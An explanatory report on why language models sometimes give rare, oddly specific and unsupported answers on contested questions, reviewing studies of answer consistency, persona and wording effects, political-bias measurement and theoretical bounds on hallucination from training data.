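# Why language models sometimes give oddly specific, unsupported answers on contested topics, and how such answers are detected

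## What makes an answer an outlier

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text by continuing the text they receive. When a user asks one of these assistants the same question several times, the wording of the answers varies, and sometimes the content does too. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence conflicts, their values differ, or both. Most answers to such a question may only describe the disagreement, while one gives an exact figure, names a study or takes a firm side. An answer that differs this sharply from the others, in content or in level of detail, is called an outlier.

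Suppose someone asks a model without web access whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and repeats the question in twenty fresh conversations. Nineteen of the answers are roughly that studies disagree and that much depends on the size of the rise. The other is that a 10% rise cuts teenage employment by 3.7%, "according to a 2016 study of 14 counties". It gives no author or journal, and no search turns up a matching study. A person who asked only once and got this answer would have no sign that it was unusual.

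### How one question gets different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This random picking is sampling, and a setting known as temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

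$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question}, \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1})$$

Every token affects the probabilities of those after it, so a small early difference can lead to a very different answer. Suppose that, in the invented case, openings like "The evidence is mixed" have 95% of the probability and openings like "A 10% rise" have 5%. Once the model has produced the less likely opening, a percentage is a normal continuation, as is a study after "according to a". But the particular percentage may have shared its probability with dozens of other figures, so a second answer that starts the same way could easily give 2.1% instead.

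The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then adjusts it further, using example answers, ratings and rewards, so that it answers questions usefully and, developers hope, makes fewer things up. Text about the minimum wage includes cautious surveys of the research, and news stories and campaign leaflets that give one percentage and one source. Post-training can make cautious answers much more probable without reducing the probability of the other kind to zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general effect as pushing undesirable responses towards the tails of the distribution, where they are atypical but still possible.

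In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. In their analysis, such errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language. The researchers do not think the token-by-token procedure is to blame, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

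Answers may differ for reasons other than sampling. Two requests that look identical to the user may include different hidden instructions or go to different versions of the model.

### Rare, specific and unsupported

The stray minimum-wage answer is rare among the model's answers. It is also specific, because it narrows the possibilities to one figure and one source, and unsupported, because there is no evidence for it in a checkable source or in anything the user gave the model. Each of these three properties can occur without the other two.

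Suppose only one of the nineteen cautious answers mentioned that employers may cut hours before they cut jobs. That answer would be rare, but it gives no figure, and economists do discuss the possibility. Now suppose all twenty answers said that opinion among economists had "shifted lately", without any evidence. That claim would be unsupported, but also vague and common. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example of an answer that is specific but neither rare nor unsupported. Asked which European country has fado as its national music, a Llama 2 model correctly answered "Portugal" each time.

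Rarity is also a poor guide to falsehood. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put factual questions to Gemma and Llama models in 30 rewordings that added no hints. They looked at questions that a model got wrong in the original wording but could get right under some other condition. For the median question of this kind, the correct answer came up in only about 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. A majority vote over those answers would throw the truth away. (These are rewordings, of course, and twenty repeats of one wording might behave differently.)

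A common answer can also be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1. If the training text contains a popular misconception, a model may give the same false answer every time.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, call a claim overcommitted when the evidence does not support it at the level of detail given. In their example, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva, but the model's draft adds an exact year that the evidence doesn't support. They split GPT-5.4's draft answers to 2,280 factual prompts into 11,705 claims, of which 7.7%, or about 900, lacked support as worded. Their totals imply that a vaguer version was supported for roughly 250 of these, while the remaining 650 or so lacked support even in vaguer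 form.

A confident tone doesn't help much in telling these cases apart. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. That difference was too small to sort answers by, and hedging separated right from wrong with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers usually call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statement a hallucination, but the term is broad. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

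Farquhar and colleagues use the narrower term confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions each time, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, and from systematic failures of reasoning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in much the same way.

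Others use "confabulation" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording or change of settings corrects, which is close to the opposite meaning, and they call an error that some rewording does correct a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the difference doesn't come from two groups being unaware of each other. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses the word in a third sense, for content that falls outside the region of plausible responses to the question when software represents the texts as points in space.

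From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in Farquhar's sense, which fits repeated questions best. By that standard, the stray minimum-wage answer is a hallucination, but it may or may not be a confabulation. If another two hundred requests produced two more county studies, one with 2.1% and one with 5.4%, the details would look arbitrary, as in a confabulation. If every stray answer contained 3.7% and 14 counties, it would be more natural to suspect that the model was drawing on a passage in its training text or garbling a real study. One stray answer among twenty is not enough to distinguish these cases.

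A close reading of an answer cannot establish whether it is correct. Marín proposes, as a working hypothesis about one family of detection methods, that a wrong answer with the same vocabulary and frame as the right one cannot be separated from it by its position in embedding space. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" both look like answers to a question about Australia's capital. An invented study that gives a year, counties and a percentage in the usual places would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

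### Lean, emphasis and refusal

An outlier is an answer that differs from the model's other answers, while a political lean is a tendency that many of them share. If all twenty minimum-wage answers focused on job losses and barely mentioned the evidence of small effects, the model would have a lean, but none of those answers would be an outlier.

Developers who test models for political bias measure several behaviors separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives separate scores for "personal political expression" (the model presents political opinions as its own), "asymmetric coverage" (it stresses one side although several legitimate viewpoints exist), and unjustified refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides to test whether the model helps both equally well, whether it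 acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses.

Some differences of emphasis are harmless. One answer may focus on small firms' costs and another on the incomes of low-paid workers, and both may be accurate. An answer with an unusual emphasis is unsupported only if it makes a claim that the evidence doesn't bear out, for instance that nobody serious disagrees. One refusal among twenty answers also stands out, but it makes no claims to check.

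*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses "outlier" differently, to mean a response that disagrees significantly with those of at least 9 out of 11 other models. A response could meet that test even if its own model gives the same response every time.

### Why contested questions are harder

An evaluator can check a birthday against the one correct date, but the minimum-wage question has no such answer key. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, calls the debate one of the oldest and most polarized in labour economics. Even the direction of the effect is disputed. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) lists the effect of the minimum wage on employment as an example where people of different ideologies expect different signs. So an evaluator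 cannot mark an answer wrong merely because it takes a side, or right because it matches most of the model's other answers.

The question also leaves open which country, how large a rise and whose employment it means, and the stray answer fills in two of these (10%, teenagers) without saying so. This seems to be normal behaviour. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and they stated an assumption or noted the gap first in only 27. Some apparent disagreement between answers may therefore come from models making different unstated assumptions about the question.

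What makes the problem tractable is that a contested answer usually contains claims that are not themselves contested. The stray answer makes at least three:

- that a 2016 study of 14 counties exists
- that it found a 3.7% fall in teenage employment after a 10% rise
- that this result holds in general

Economists could argue about the last for years. The other two are matters of record, and a librarian could settle them in an afternoon.

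Even without a study, a reader can roughly check the figure. Economists often use the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* reports an average elasticity that implies job losses offset only about 13% of the potential wage gains. At that ratio, a 3.7% fall in teenage employment would require teenage wages to rise by about 28%, far more than one would expect from a 10% rise in the minimum. An individual study can differ greatly from the average, so this doesn't refute the figure, but it does suggest that a reader should want to see the supporting study, and here there is none.

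### The evidence on single answers

No published study appears to isolate the event in the example, where one of several repeated answers to a contested question is much more specific than the rest. The literature is large and such a study may well exist, but for now the evidence has to come from related work. Much of that work concerns factual questions with known answers, like the birthdays and the drug target above.

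Studies of political stance cover the right sort of topic but tend to look for a model's typical position. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), for example, measures whether a model's stance stays the same when the question is asked in different ways. Combining answers can also hide an outlier. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a majority vote over three paraphrases and acknowledges that this can mask a 2–1 split. Research on rare outputs has more suitable methods but a different subject. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of an unusual response to a single question, down to about 1 in 10,000 with only 500 samples, but it studies harmful responses rather than unsupported percentages.

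In *Same question, different history*, probably the closest study of such answers, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Most of the 75,896 answers acknowledged the dispute, but 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact without mentioning a rival. These answers usually named a real claimant, so they are better evidence of unwarranted firmness than of invented detail. The rate ranged from 1 or 2% in some models to 11 or 12% in others, and from zero for calculus to 23.6% for insulin.

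Guey and colleagues sent every prompt to every model five times, which is nearly the experiment needed to identify outliers, but their main results pool the repeats. The 4.6% could come from prompts that drew a flat answer once in five tries or all five times, and only the first kind of answer would be an outlier as defined here. They have released the raw answers, so someone could still count how often each prompt drew a flat answer from each model.

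## How much answers on contested topics normally vary

The stray minimum-wage answer is an outlier only if the other nineteen are fairly alike. If the model switched between "probably some job losses" and "probably none" every few tries, one firm answer would not stand out. Identifying an outlier therefore requires knowing how much answers normally vary when someone repeats a question word for word, when the wording changes, and when a different person asks. These cases should be considered separately because answers differ for a different reason in each, but several of the available studies change two things at once.

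### Repeating a question word for word

A model's answers to a repeated question usually have much the same general meaning. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to each of 25 models. They collected 50 answers per request at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves plenty of room for variety. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared every pair of answers by cosine similarity:

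$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The similarity score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of cases (each case is one request put to one model), the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models' 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group were versions of "time is a weaver".

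Few of those requests were contested questions, and creative writing was the largest category in the collection they came from. Balani and Panda (2026) studied more relevant questions in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*. They asked a Gemini model four unsettled philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, 30 times each. They reduced every answer to its stance and main reason, and defined instability as one minus the average cosine similarity. All four questions scored between 0.18 and 0.20. Four questions with checkable answers averaged 0.105, but with so few questions the difference could be chance (p = 0.057).

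Yes-or-no verdicts are also fairly stable when a question is repeated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models on 100 moral scenarios, three times each, in both "instant" mode and "thinking" mode, where the model generates reasoning before it answers. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict changed between repeats on 0 to 7 of the scenarios.

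That probably understates the variation a user would see on a contested question. Madur set the temperature to 0 for three of the five models, which removes most of the randomness. All five models also agreed on 79 of the scenarios in instant mode, so many of the scenarios were not very contested. With three repeats, an answer that has a 5% chance of appearing each time has only about a one in seven chance of appearing at all.

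Switching between instant and thinking mode had an effect of similar size. It changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 9% for Qwen3.5. Someone comparing answers without knowing that the mode had changed might attribute the difference to chance.

Some evidence suggests that models' answers vary more on public controversies than on private dilemmas. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had models from five families write lists of arguments, starting with those based on the values the models ranked highest. They collected ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.9 and checked whether the values came in the same order each time. The order was more stable for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, than for topics such as crime and technology. These models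 had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones may well behave differently.

### Changing the wording

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) is the standard earlier work on rewording. The researchers wrote about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, with several questions per topic and several paraphrases of each question. The models chose between options such as "yes" and "no". The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, rather than sampling answers.

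This gives one probability distribution per wording, $P_1, \dots, P_n$. The researchers found the distribution $C^*$ that lies closest to all of them on average, and took the average distance from it as the inconsistency:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{JS}(C^* \,\|\, P_i)$$

Here $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 0 means the wording made no difference to the probabilities. With two options, the worst possible score is about 0.46, which a model gets if it switches completely from one option to the other.

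They calculated this score across paraphrases of one question and across different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Some variation across a topic is to be expected, since a person can disapprove of euthanasia and still not want to ban it.

Moore and colleagues gave the same controversial US questions to 165 people, of whom 81 answered paraphrases and 84 answered related questions on a topic. The larger models were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the researchers had no probabilities for the human participants and counted each person's answer as 100% for one option. A person who switched sides got the highest possible inconsistency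 score, while a model that moved from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" would get a low one, even though its most likely answer had changed.

Models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving or national parks, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Results also varied widely among controversial topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. Its base version, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, was more even, scoring about 0.2 and 0.1. A single figure for "contested topics" would therefore be a poor baseline, and judging an outlier requires knowing how the same model behaves on the same topic.

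These models are now two years old, but wording still affects answers in later work. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, isolated this effect most cleanly. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off so that any change in the answer had to come from the change in the question. They discarded rewordings that failed either of two automatic checks for equivalent meaning.

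Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but grades on individual questions varied much more. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings. Up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received at least two different grades. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong dates would have counted as agreement. The content of the answers therefore probably varied more than the grades did. None of the questions was contested in the sense used here, but if rewording can change an answer about a date, it can probably also change an answer about the minimum wage.

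*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 political issues, using three wordings for each issue. The study found that in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or about one in five, at least one wording drew the opposite stance. Mistral-7B, a small model, reversed its stance on 11 issues, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so on one each. Eight of the nine models reversed their stance on the Kashmir dispute.

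However, the researchers put each wording to each model only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the 42 reversals might have happened even if they had asked the same wording three times. Some of the questions also named two parties and asked which was justified. That format leaves little room for saying that the matter is disputed, so one-sided answers are normal. Madur found less variation in yes-or-no moral verdicts. Every model in every mode gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of equivalent scenarios, though with only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be much lower.

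#### Format

A model's stance can change more with the format of a request than with its wording. *Whose Side Are You On?* tested models' stances on politicians' social media posts in three formats: five versions of a multiple-choice question, a direct reply to the politician, and a comment on the post. In 2,000 cases with a mid-sized Gemma model at a temperature of 0, at least four of the five multiple-choice versions agreed 73% of the time. Among those cases, the direct reply matched the multiple-choice stance only 59.8% of the time, and all three formats agreed in 48.9%.

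Much of this disagreement is mild. Across the multiple-choice versions alone, agreement between the same Gemma model's answers was 49.5%, rising to 68.2% when the researchers left out neutral and "not sure" answers. So the model moved between neutrality and a side more often than it switched sides. If the stray minimum-wage answer had only leaned towards job losses, it would look like fairly ordinary variation, but the 3.7% and the 14 counties are much harder to explain that way.

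#### Language

In the same study of 24 issues, the language of the prompt had a large effect on the answers. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers asked each question in both languages. The stance reversed between languages in 36.7% of cases, which would be 18 of 49 if all seven models that could handle the translations are counted. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

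The researchers suggest that a prompt in Turkish makes the model rely more on Turkish texts, which more often support the Turkish position. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and machine translation may have changed the meaning of some prompts. In a 2024 study, by contrast, Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The two results are compatible because most of the questions in the 2024 study were about one country's domestic debates, where there is less reason to expect texts in two languages to take opposite sides.

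### Changing the person who asks

Chat assistants often have some information about the user and may adjust their answers to it. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different people different facts. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics and repeated each request for 100 personas. These were invented people with an age, sex, education, occupation and other traits, drawn from a dataset designed to match the US population. The researchers left the temperature at its default and compared the 100 answers on each topic by cosine similarity.

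The average score across models was 0.8555, ranging from 0.6719 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for Grok-4. The differences between topics were smaller:

| Question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| How are housing costs changing in America? | 0.8208 |
| US government policies on collecting personal information | 0.8245 |
| Changes in abortion access | 0.8392 |
| Causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict | 0.8409 |
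| Crime rates among illegal immigrants | 0.8768 |
| The US trade deficit | 0.9245 |

Controversy doesn't explain this order very well. Housing costs came last, although they are less of a partisan issue than abortion, and the question about immigrant crime came second from the top. Banyas and colleagues suggest that the available sources matter more. The US government publishes standard monthly figures on the trade deficit, whereas there are many ways to measure housing costs, and they differ by region and period. If they are right, the minimum wage should be closer to housing than to trade, since there are many studies and no official figure for the effect on jobs. (They did not include it, so this is a guess.)

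Empty or invalid responses explain a few of the low scores. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave several such responses on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where it scored 0.488, the lowest result for any model on any topic.

#### Whether the personas caused the variation

Since the models sample at random, 100 answers would differ somewhat even if the same person asked every time. To estimate this variation, each model answered one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times for a single persona. In 20 of the 25 models, answers were less similar across different personas than in this control, as measured by cosine similarity. If personas made no difference, one would expect that in about half the models.

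The researchers also compared the names of organisations, agencies and so on in the answers. They divided the number of names that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

By this measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across personas, about the number expected by chance. Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mainly change the emphasis of an answer and have less effect on which organisations and people it mentions.

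The control is too narrow to show how much of the variation comes from the personas. It used one persona and one topic, genetically modified food, while the main experiment used 15 topics. If the researchers compared the control with each model's score across all 15, part of the gap could come from the topic, because genetically modified food also scored above average in the main experiment (0.872). The result for 20 of 25 models makes some persona effect likely, but most of the differences between answers could still have appeared without the personas.

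Some effects of the persona were plain when the researchers looked at groups of similar answers. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave answers that fell into one large group and one small one. Every persona in the small group was under 21, and the answers used simple analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. Without seeing the personas, a reader could easily have taken these answers for outliers. Qwen3-Max's answers to the same question split more evenly. Some opened with facts about border enforcement and others with geography, and the personas that got the enforcement openings were older on average (39 against 21).

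These prompts described the user, including their marital status and level of education. Most people don't give a chatbot these details, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

### Why some studies find sameness and others find reversals

Jiang and colleagues found that most repeated answers are near copies of each other, while the study of 24 political issues found reversals in about a fifth of cases. The results differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared the general meaning of the answers, while the political study compared only which side the model took. Two answers can discuss the same studies in the same order and still take opposite sides, and their embeddings may be very close.

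One of Balani and Panda's checkable questions asked whether a piece of code was correct. The model gave the right answer all 30 times, yet the instability score was 0.187, slightly higher than the 0.181 for free will. The score evidently reflected differences in how the model explained its answer. Balani and Panda acknowledge that cosine similarity is not good at distinguishing a reworded stance from a different one.

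An average also hides rare answers. Suppose that in the invented minimum-wage case the nineteen cautious answers have a similarity of 0.90 with each other, and the stray one has a similarity of 0.60 with each of them. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, of which only 19 include the stray answer. The average is then

$$\frac{171 \times 0.90 + 19 \times 0.60}{190} = 0.87$$

Any one of $n$ answers appears in $2/n$ of the pairs of answers, which is 4% for the 50 answers per request in *Artificial Hivemind* and 2% for the 100 personas in *ConsistencyAI*. Average similarity can therefore be high even when an occasional answer is nothing like the others.

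Answers can include different facts even when their overall meaning and verdict are the same. Banyas and colleagues give two answers from a Qwen model on the origins of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. One focused on Arab leaders' rejection of the United Nations partition plan, and the other on Jewish and Arab national movements both wanting self-determination in the same territory. The researchers consider both accounts factually correct, but each would leave a reader with a different impression.

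The evidence is mixed on whether answers look less consistent when examined more closely. In Madur's experiment, the stated reasons were less stable than the verdicts. Across repeats, a model's stated ethical framework changed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, while its verdict changed on 0 to 7. In *ConsistencyAI*, however, changing the persona had a clearer effect on the general meaning of answers than on the names mentioned.

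The choice of comparison probably isn't the whole explanation either. Asking for a motto or a metaphor is very different from asking who is right in a territorial dispute, and the political study changed the wording while Jiang and colleagues' main test did not. They report that paraphrases of a request can lead to answers with identical phrases, but they give examples rather than a rate. A proper test would score one set of repeated answers to contested questions for general meaning, verdict and choice of facts. No study appears to have done this yet.

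### Whether a model with varying answers can have values

Researchers disagree about what inconsistent answers show. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary, but not sufficient, for having a value, and they set aside whether models have beliefs at all. On their view, a model that supports legal euthanasia in one phrasing and opposes it in another can't be said to value personal autonomy, or anything else that would settle the question. They found the larger models consistent on the whole, with exceptions such as euthanasia. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* summarises a similar argument by Lunardi and colleagues, that answers that change with the wording may reflect a poor grasp of the concepts rather than a political bias.

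A model's average lean can be steady even when its answers vary. For example, a model might support a higher minimum wage in 80% of its answers and oppose it in 20%, this week and next, however the question is phrased. No single answer would be predictable, but the lean would be measurable and would affect a large population of users. *Whose Side Are You On?* offers some support for this view. It examines 30 cases in which a model's stance differed between formats, and reports many weak or qualified statements, along with refusals and replies that missed the main point of the post. It concludes that such disagreement does not necessarily mean the underlying stance is unstable.

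Their main results also show both a lean and a lot of inconsistency. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party and consistently opposed 17. Of 100 posts from the Russian opposition, it consistently supported 42 and consistently opposed 2. The contrast between the two groups is clear, even though most of the ruling party's posts drew no stable support or opposition. This is only partial evidence for the reply, because the researchers left the inconsistent cases out of these counts, and nobody knows whether those would lean the same way.

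The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Moore and colleagues measured probabilities, not individual answers. The imaginary model above gives "support" a probability of 80% in every wording, so its inconsistency score would be exactly 0, even though one in five sampled answers would oppose the majority. The remaining dispute is whether a fixed set of odds counts as a value. We would probably call a person who answered that way undecided, but a model has the same conversation with millions of people, so its odds may be what matters most.

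A perfect consistency score of 0 on this measure is no evidence that outliers are absent. The model in the minimum-wage example, which has a 5% chance of a firm opening, would also score 0 if that chance were the same for every wording.

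## How training text leaves rare, specific answers in a model

The model in the minimum-wage example opens with a firm, specific claim about one time in twenty. Part of that tendency probably comes from pretraining. At that stage, software compares the probability the model gave to each next token with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. The quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss:

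$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from, $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution, and $x$ is a piece of text. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If real documents have a date at some point in the text, the model has to put probability on dates there, even when it has no basis for preferring one date over another.

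### Guessing a birthday

This is roughly what happened when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Almost any real document that contains "Adam Kalai was born on" continues with a date. A model whose training text didn't include the right date gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability over the plausible dates. Sampling then picks one, and the user sees an exact date with no sign that hundreds of others were about as likely. If all 365 were equally likely, the answer would be right about 0.3% of the time.

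Kalai and colleagues also asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and three different years (2002, 2005 and 2007), all wrong, and two of them named the wrong university. Each title was plausible for a computer-science dissertation, and each year was in the right decade. All three assistants had been through post-training, which had not stopped them from guessing.

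### Why clean text would not be enough

In the peer-reviewed version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can still invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof compares the task of generating statements with that of judging them.

For the judging task, imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the (error-free) training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile. It counts a statement as valid if its own probability for that statement is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all plausible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem says that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

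$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible.
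- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with false statements that the model accepts and true ones that it rejects. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Each false statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the pile, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the pile, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

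If the model rejects true statements, it gives each of them a probability too low to pass the threshold. But when $\delta$ is small, the model and the training distribution must give about the same total probability to the statements below the threshold. The true statements there can have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must go to false statements.

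For example, a question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.005. If a model misclassified 10% of birthday statements and $\delta$ were 0.01, at least 18% of the birthday statements it generated would be false.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem doesn't give the number of facts a model will be unable to judge, so Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices picked at random, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. The chance that the next notice is about somebody new is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Many one-off facts in a sample are a sign that many more are missing from it.

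Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-off facts in the training text the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s_N, \qquad s_N = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

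where $N$ is the number of training examples, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and $s_N$ is a margin that shrinks as $N$ grows. The 20% is therefore approximate. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 18%. With one million it gives about 8%, and with 10,000 it gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so for large $N$ the bound can't be much improved.

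By the same reasoning, models should seldom get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them so often, and in practice they seldom do.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on models simple enough to control completely. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. It then generated 10,000 new records, choosing each item based only on the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% because miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of one-off facts. Miao and Kearns also trained larger language models further on short biographies, and report that false output again rose with the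 share of one-off facts.

The film models make things up by recombining their training text, for example by attaching the director of one film to the cast of another. Each link in the chain occurred somewhere in that text. A chat assistant might invent a "2016 study of 14 counties" in a similar way, taking the year from one abstract and the counties from another. This is a guess, because chat assistants take far more of the preceding text into account than the film models do.

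### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that the model is well calibrated. Real training text contains many mistakes, which should only add to the model's errors.

Calibration matters more. There is a good reason to expect it after pretraining. If the loss would fall when the model raised or lowered the probability of everything above the threshold by the same factor, training would normally have made that change already. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound is therefore a statement about models fresh from pretraining, and an assistant that has been through post-training may do better. (A later section explains how scoring that rewards guesses can work against this.)

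Kalai and colleagues stress that invention is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They describe a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a birthday, but its output would be a very poor imitation of human text.

The result for facts seen once also assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random with no pattern behind it. Birthdays come close to fitting this assumption. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala makes the stronger assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) describes this as assuming that, outside its training text, the model has no reliable signal to tell facts from falsehoods.

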